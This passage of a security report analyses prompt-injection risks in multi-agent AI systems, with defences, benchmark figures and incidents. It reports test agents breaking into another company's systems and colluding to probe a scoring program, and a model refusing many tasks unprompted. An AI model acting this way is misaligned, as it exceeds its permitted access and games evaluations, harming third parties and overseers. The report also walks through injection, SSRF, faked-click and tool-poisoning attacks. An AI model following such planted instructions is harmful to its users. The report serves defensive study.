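| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 28% | 13% | 7% |

The task figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because the model refused the other 52 even without an attack.

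With multi-CaMeL, the two models that most needed protection, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about two-thirds fewer tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss modest for the strongest models, but GPT-5.5 completed about a quarter fewer tasks with no measurable gain in security, since it had already resisted every attack in the benchmark. The loss also depends on the type of task. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5 lost only 8 percentage points, while Fable 5 lost about 20.

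Most of the failures happened because the program had fixed its steps before anyone saw the data. In others, an agent couldn't find data for the requested period or machine and returned similar data instead, and the program continued. The example assistant could make the same mistake by calculating Halden's refund from last year's price list.

The guarantee is also limited to trees, in which each agent has one superior, so it doesn't extend to a shared store like M. Outside text can still determine which of the program's existing branches runs. The interpreter fails to track some indirect influences, so an untrusted value can keep a trusted label. The tests ran without data policies, so the results concern control over the agents' actions more than data confidentiality.

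It is unclear how widely companies have adopted CaMeL. The results above come from benchmarks. To use it, a company would first have to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the planner has to write its program before seeing any output. Large developers publicly recommend simpler measures. In October 2025 Meta still preferred conventional software guardrails and human approval, and OpenAI's guide recommends narrow permissions and approval for sensitive actions.

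Sequeira and colleagues use the origin of text less strictly. Their system, Agent-Sentry, records whether each value in a tool call came from the user, a trusted source or an untrusted one, and learns from past runs which combinations are normal. It blocks or allows the clear cases, checks the uncertain ones against a list of known values, and leaves the rest to a language model. It blocked 94.3 percent of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95 percent of harmless runs. It needs no hand-written policies, but it relies on the agent to report where its values came from, and an injection might make the agent report this falsely.

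### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it since. In the graph, signing removes the edges through which an outsider could forge or alter messages, but it leaves the edge from R to O. If an email misleads R, R's report and O's resulting order to C both carry valid signatures. A company worried mainly about misleading emails therefore shouldn't be reassured by Paul and Nandy's low figure for attacks through signed messages.

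As long as all five agents run on one machine, signing mainly helps investigators trace which agent passed on a false claim. A signed statement of the text's original source would give O more information, but O could rely on it only if the harness had tracked the source, because R might get it wrong.

### Detectors that watch the whole graph

A filter on a single edge is easy to bypass if it accepts or rejects each text as a whole. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a shop's chatbot accepts only questions about furniture, but a customer gets an unrelated request past the filter by adding it to a question about a sofa. Some newer detectors instead compare messages from the whole group of agents. Three of them are designed to detect much the same kind of attacker, who starts with control of a few agents' instructions, tools or memories and misleads the other agents over several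 rounds.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) converts each agent's messages into vectors after every round. A neural network trained on simulated attacks combines these vectors with the graph and estimates how likely each agent is to be compromised. The system then cuts the suspected agents' outgoing edges for the next round. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time after three rounds without the defence and 28 percent with it. The rate before the agents talked was 29 percent, so the defence roughly stopped the spread but did not undo the initial damage.

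Agents that have already been misled can keep spreading harmful content after the original attackers are cut off. INFA-Guard therefore tries to detect these infected agents as well as the attackers. An infected agent must have a hostile or infected neighbour, so the system corrects classifications that break this rule. It replaces each attacker with a copy of an agent it considers safe, and uses a language model to remove harmful content from the infected agents' replies. In Zhou and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, tool attacks succeeded 68 percent of the time with no defence, 13 percent with G-Safeguard and 2 percent with INFA-Guard.

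PropGuard, by Yan and colleagues, tries to find where the trouble began. It first gives every reply a quick risk score. A model trained for the purpose then explores outwards from the riskiest replies, reading the messages, memories and tool results around them. A diagnosis step decides which replies are harmful and whether the cause was a message, a tool, a memory or the agent itself. PropGuard corrects the earliest cause and reruns the steps that depended on it. Yan and colleagues compared the three systems on agents in a chain, and found these attack success rates:

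| Defence | Prompt injection, common-sense questions | Tool attacks | Poisoned memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 44.0% | 29.3% |
| G-Safeguard | 26.7% | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| INFA-Guard | 29.7% | 20.0% | 10.3% |
| PropGuard | 16.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

Rankings like this can change from one test to another. INFA-Guard did worse than G-Safeguard on the common-sense questions here, but better in Zhou and colleagues' own tests, with 23 percent against G-Safeguard's 32 percent. The attacks also came from existing datasets. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks succeeded against other detectors, which is a reason to expect higher rates from an attacker who revises the text.

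The remedies suit groups of similar agents that discuss a question. In the example assistant, cutting O's outgoing edges would stop all work, and replacing D with a copy of W would leave no agent able to search the records. Rerunning the steps after a bad email could correct a refund, but it couldn't recall a contract that C had already sent.

With *SentinelAgent*, the company would also have to protect the monitor as carefully as D, because the record that it reads contains customers' data.

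### Two changes to the example assistant

Two changes to the harness would cut every path from R to C's network access, if no agent can edit its own standing instructions. One is to close C's internet connection as soon as R returns anything (or the store M does, in the variant that has one) and keep it closed until the request ends. This removes the last edge of R → O → C → internet, and of the longer walk through D, even if the email has misled both O and C.

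The other change removes what is left over from earlier requests. Before each new request, the harness clears all five agents' contexts, empties C's working folder and stops any program that C left running. Otherwise, yesterday's email might still be in O's context, or the attacker's script might still be in C's folder when the connection opens.

The request about Halden would still work, because C's script needs no connection. But an employee could no longer ask for a refund based on a customer's email and have C convert it at today's exchange rate in the same request. C also couldn't install a missing software package while working on a complaint. The company could reduce these limitations by installing common packages in advance and having an ordinary program fetch exchange rates every morning. Employees would also have to repeat details in follow-up requests, since an agent with an empty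 context can't interpret "do the same for Morrow". In the variant with M, C would lose its connection for any request that used the notes.

The changes don't meet every objective. A misled C can still run the attacker's script offline and return a wrong refund. O can also send Halden's records to R inside a web address, and R will leak them by opening it. Meta's advice for a travel assistant would close this route by allowing only addresses that come from trusted sources and none that an agent has composed. R could then open the sites of known carriers but not a link in a customer's email, so an employee would have to check the link or open it themselves. If the company decides against this restriction, its next test should aim the hostile emails at R's web tool, because an attacker who found C's connection closed would probably try that next.

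## Checking the threat model against real incidents

The company's own tests cover only the attacks it thought of. Published incidents show paths that other people found, so they help check whether the graph is complete. Because anyone can draw a path after reading about it, a fair test is whether the procedure for drawing the graph would have produced that path beforehand.

Published cases also differ in what they prove. A demonstration by researchers shows that an attack works. A disclosed vulnerability is a flaw that a vendor has acknowledged, though perhaps nobody has exploited it. An attack by criminals shows that someone found an attack path worth using. Nearly all the cases below in which one agent influenced another are demonstrations or disclosed vulnerabilities.

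### Servers that fetch any address

In October 2026 several outlets reported, based on the work of independent security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin, that hostile instructions could pass from agent to agent inside large organisations. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists five organisations that fixed flaws Mohiuddin had reported: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* gives the same list without Tangerang, and adds the security firm Rapid7 and the US federal government. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal servers still have unresolved findings.

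The flaws are in MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. An agent gives the server a web address or part of one, and the server sends a request without checking where the address leads. This flaw, called server-side request forgery (SSRF), lets whoever steers the agent reach machines that are closed to outsiders but open to the server.

OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026), a public vulnerability record dated 31 July, describes the flaw in Google's MCP Toolbox. An attacker's text gets an agent to call the tool with a crafted path. The path can make the permitted site return a redirect, which the toolbox follows to an internal address. The entry point is any text the agent reads, and the edges run from the agent to the toolbox and on to the internal network. The attack threatens both confidentiality and integrity. The flaw's severity score is 8.0 out of 10, with exploitation listed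 as unreported. Rapid7's flaw scored 2.7, and the company fixed it in September.

On JPMorgan's server, one tool checked addresses against a list of permitted sites, while another fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers. A threat model copied from the original project would therefore have missed this attack path.

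The example assistant could have the same gap. Its graph shows R's web tool connecting to the internet, but the tool may also have access to the company's network. If D's database accepts requests from inside that network without a password, an email could get R to fetch customer records without going through O or D. The graph would miss this edge if it showed only the sites R is supposed to visit. An engineer could find it by listing every machine the tool can connect to.

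Checking the address once is not enough, because a hostile domain name can point to a public machine during the check and to an internal one a moment later. *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for an internet standards body, therefore requires servers to check the IP address when they connect and again after every redirect. It also recommends network limits enforced by the operating system, so that a mistake in the server doesn't expose everything.

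### Is protocol pivoting a new attack?

In *Protocol Pivoting* (2026), Mohiuddin describes a longer attack of that name, which enters through one protocol, exploits the trust between protocols, and gains abilities that only another protocol provides. In Syed's account, an injected instruction makes an agent call an internal service through MCP. The agent then delegates a task through A2A to a second agent, which inherits the first agent's trust and negotiates with an outside service in its name. Infobae notes that such chains are hard to detect because each agent may be doing exactly what its designers intended.

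The fixes are much better evidence for the first step than for the later ones. The published descriptions of the Google and JPMorgan flaws involve an agent and a server, but no second agent. Mohiuddin's draft leaves movement between protocols for further analysis, and he tested his scanner only on servers set up to contain the flaws. This evidence is therefore too limited to support the claim in *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* that attackers could in every case make agents pass on hostile instructions.

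Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec objects that protocol pivoting is essentially prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* similarly describes SSRF in MCP servers as an old web vulnerability in a new setting. Both descriptions fit the Google case, where injected text can supply the path and an ordinary web flaw lets the server send the request.

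How the company draws its graph matters more than what it calls the attack. If one team models MCP and another models A2A, the first graph may end at the agent where the second begins, and neither will contain the whole path. A single graph of all channels would show the whole path.

The flaw seems common. BlueRock Security scanned more than 7,000 MCP servers and found a similar exposure in 36.7 percent of them, though CloudTweaks (2026) cautions that this figure covers one pattern in one collection of servers and isn't an industry-wide rate. Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. The five fixes support his prediction, but they don't show how often teams avoid the mistake.

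### One agent enlists another

The clearest case of one agent enlisting another involves ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle internal requests. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni showed that a user with few permissions could write hostile text in a field of a support ticket. When an employee with more permissions later asked an agent to work on the ticket, the text could make that agent enlist a more powerful one to read or change records and send the data out. The second agent acted with the employee's permissions, so the attack broke both confidentiality and integrity of control.

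ServiceNow's default settings put the agents in the same team and let them discover each other. The company said the system was working as intended and updated its documentation. A graph of all permitted channels would have included the link between the two agents, but a graph of the messages sent in ordinary tasks could have missed it, because handling a harmless ticket might never require that link.

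RBC-Ukraine, citing The Register, reports that Pillar Security found a similar path in the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit. The repository had a public bot with few privileges and a second bot with many. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the first bot write a comment containing the tag that calls the second. Because the system treated the first bot as a trusted collaborator, it accepted the tag as a developer's request. The second bot could then read access tokens and change comments.

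Google fixed the flaw but refused to pay a bounty, because the attack also needed social engineering and a person's final approval. These requirements make the path harder to use, but a threat model should still include it. The bots communicated through a comment thread that people also used, so the thread belongs in the graph as a shared store. Its label would have shown that strangers could influence a comment that the second bot obeyed.

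An attacker can also add a rogue agent to the system. In April 2025, Trustwave SpiderLabs showed that such an agent could receive every task in an A2A system by misrepresenting its abilities, according to The Hacker News' *Critical MCP and A2A Flaws* (2025). The entry point is the rogue agent's card, and the first edge runs from the card to the orchestrator that reads it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a related demonstration in which hostile text on a card could make the system send user data to the attacker.

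### When the graph matches the settings but not the system

Elad Meged, an engineer at Novee Security, attacked coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the vendors' own repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes the attack. An outsider proposes a code change and writes a bug report in its description. The agent takes shell commands from the report, gets them approved because they look safe, and posts their output in the public thread. Anthropic's system revealed secrets this way.

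The sink here was a public reply, which is easy to leave out of a diagram because replying is the agent's normal work. Anthropic fixed each vulnerability Meged reported, but he said each fix showed him where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets without any outgoing connection to an attacker, so a list of forbidden connections would not have been enough. The threat model needed to include everything an outsider could read afterwards.

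The other two systems show different ways a graph can be incomplete. Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce a restriction the operator had configured when it ran a command, so a graph based on the settings would have left out an edge that existed. Google's advisory gives the flaw the maximum severity score, 10.0. In OpenAI's Codex CLI, workflows with several stages could share a workspace, and each stage treated the previous stage's output as trusted. That workspace does the same job as the notes store M, even if the developer thinks of it as an ordinary folder.

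Another flaw let a single email make an agent run code. Researchers at Salt Labs sent hidden instructions to a Gmail account connected to Manus, a general-purpose agent. Manus detected the unencoded instructions and warned the user. When the researchers encoded a simple, harmless program in an obscure form of JavaScript, the agent ran it while trying to decode the message. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that this time Manus warned the user only after the code had run. Manus's developer has since fixed the flaw.

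A graph would have shown the path from mail to code, since Manus could use both. Whoever drew the graph might still have trusted the detector to block that path. A detector counts as a barrier in a threat model only if it acts before the sink.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a demonstration in which Manifold Security used one browser extension to control another, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, without any hostile text. Claude's extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks but did not check that a person had clicked. Six lines of code in the other extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar. A graph that records only text would miss this path, even though the agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. The company should also draw an edge for anything that can start an agent, such as a click, a timer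 or a new file.

### What criminals have done

CloudSEK, a security vendor, describes a package called postmark-mcp as the first confirmed malicious MCP server outside research. The package let agents send email, and in September 2025 its developer added a line that secretly copied each message to an outside address. The attack entered through a software update, and the data left through the mail tool. The backdoor broke confidentiality without misleading any model, so a test of resistance to prompt injection would not have found it. A threat model that listed the tool's supplier as a possible attacker would have covered this attack.

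Researchers had already shown that a supplier could also attack through the text the model reads. According to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), Invariant Labs built a server in April 2025 that appeared to offer a random fact each day. After the user installed it, the server changed its tool description to instruct the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker's number. The agent did this with the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved. A company that reviewed tools only at installation would have missed both the backdoor and the changed description.

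*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are also developing tools for attacks through documents and web pages. SmarterArticles, citing a July report by the security company Check Point, adds that attackers now plant configuration files that agents load and trust in later sessions. AgentWorm used the same method in the laboratory to make its attack persist. These tools show that criminals intend to carry out such attacks, but not how often they succeed.

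### How common the attempts are

Two measurements suggest that prompt injection attempts are increasing. Google's 2026 study of public web pages found that malicious injection attempts rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Check Point's detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts it observed.

The figures can't be combined into a single trend. Google counted text on pages, whether or not any agent read it. Check Point counted detections in its own data, which depend on who its customers are and how sensitive its detector is. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of harmless prompts, about half of a 1 percent detection rate would be false alarms. The company can't predict from either figure how many of R's emails will be hostile, so it should count suspicious messages in its own mail.

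The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how many attacks occur. CloudSEK reports more than 30 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, clients and infrastructure in January and February 2026, but that number partly depends on how many researchers were looking for them.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* divides an attack into seven stages, from the first injection, through stages such as persistence and movement to other systems, to the final harm. Of the 36 prominent studies and incidents it examines, at least 21 involved attacks that went through four or more stages. The sample mixes demonstrations with real incidents and favours well-known cases, so 21 of 36 is not an estimate of how often real attacks get that far. The number of stages also doesn't measure spread between agents, because an attack can go through four stages inside one agent or cross three agents within a single stage.

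### An incident with no outside attacker

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source about a week later. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

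The influence travelled from one agent to another over a channel that was not supposed to exist, and no outsider had planted an instruction. The sink was access to another company's computers. An analyst who accepted the description of the agents as "isolated" would have drawn no edges between them. Listing every resource that more than one agent could write to and read from would have been more likely to reveal the channel.

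The incident also shows a gap in the objectives for the example assistant. Integrity of control is meant to stop outside text from controlling what the agents do, but the agents in the incident influenced each other with text they had written themselves. The objective should also forbid agents from acting beyond the employee's request, whoever wrote the text that led to the action.

### What the standard lists leave out

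OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The list includes hijacked goals, misused tools, abused identities and privileges, compromised suppliers, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and rogue agents. Every case above fits at least one category, but knowing the category isn't enough to know where to look for the attack path.

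| Case | Closest OWASP category | What the drawing needed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's MCP Toolbox | Tool misuse | Every machine the server can reach |
| ServiceNow | Insecure communication between agents | Every agent that another agent may call |
| Google's two bots | Identity and privilege abuse | The comment thread, as a shared store |
| Anthropic's coding agent | Goal hijack | The public reply, as a way out for data |
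| Claude for Chrome | Identity and privilege abuse | Clicks that another program can fake |
| postmark-mcp | Supply chain | The tool's author, as a possible attacker |
| OpenAI's test agents | Rogue agents | Any resource that several agents share |

The categories overlap. ServiceNow's case could also count as goal hijacking or abuse of privileges, so two analysts could produce different category counts from the same incidents. Ranking defences by those counts would therefore be unreliable. The list is more useful as a set of questions to ask about each edge.

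A list of separate risks also makes it easy to approve each step of a multi-step attack. In Anthropic's case, running a harmless-looking command and posting its output were each acceptable on its own, but doing one after the other caused the leak. A company could check off all ten risks on a list without asking what happens when the output of one step becomes the input of the next.

David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has a similar limitation, since it is mainly about a single model and its tools. As with Meta's Rule of Two, the company has to extend the article's advice on limiting damage to everything R can cause the other agents to do.
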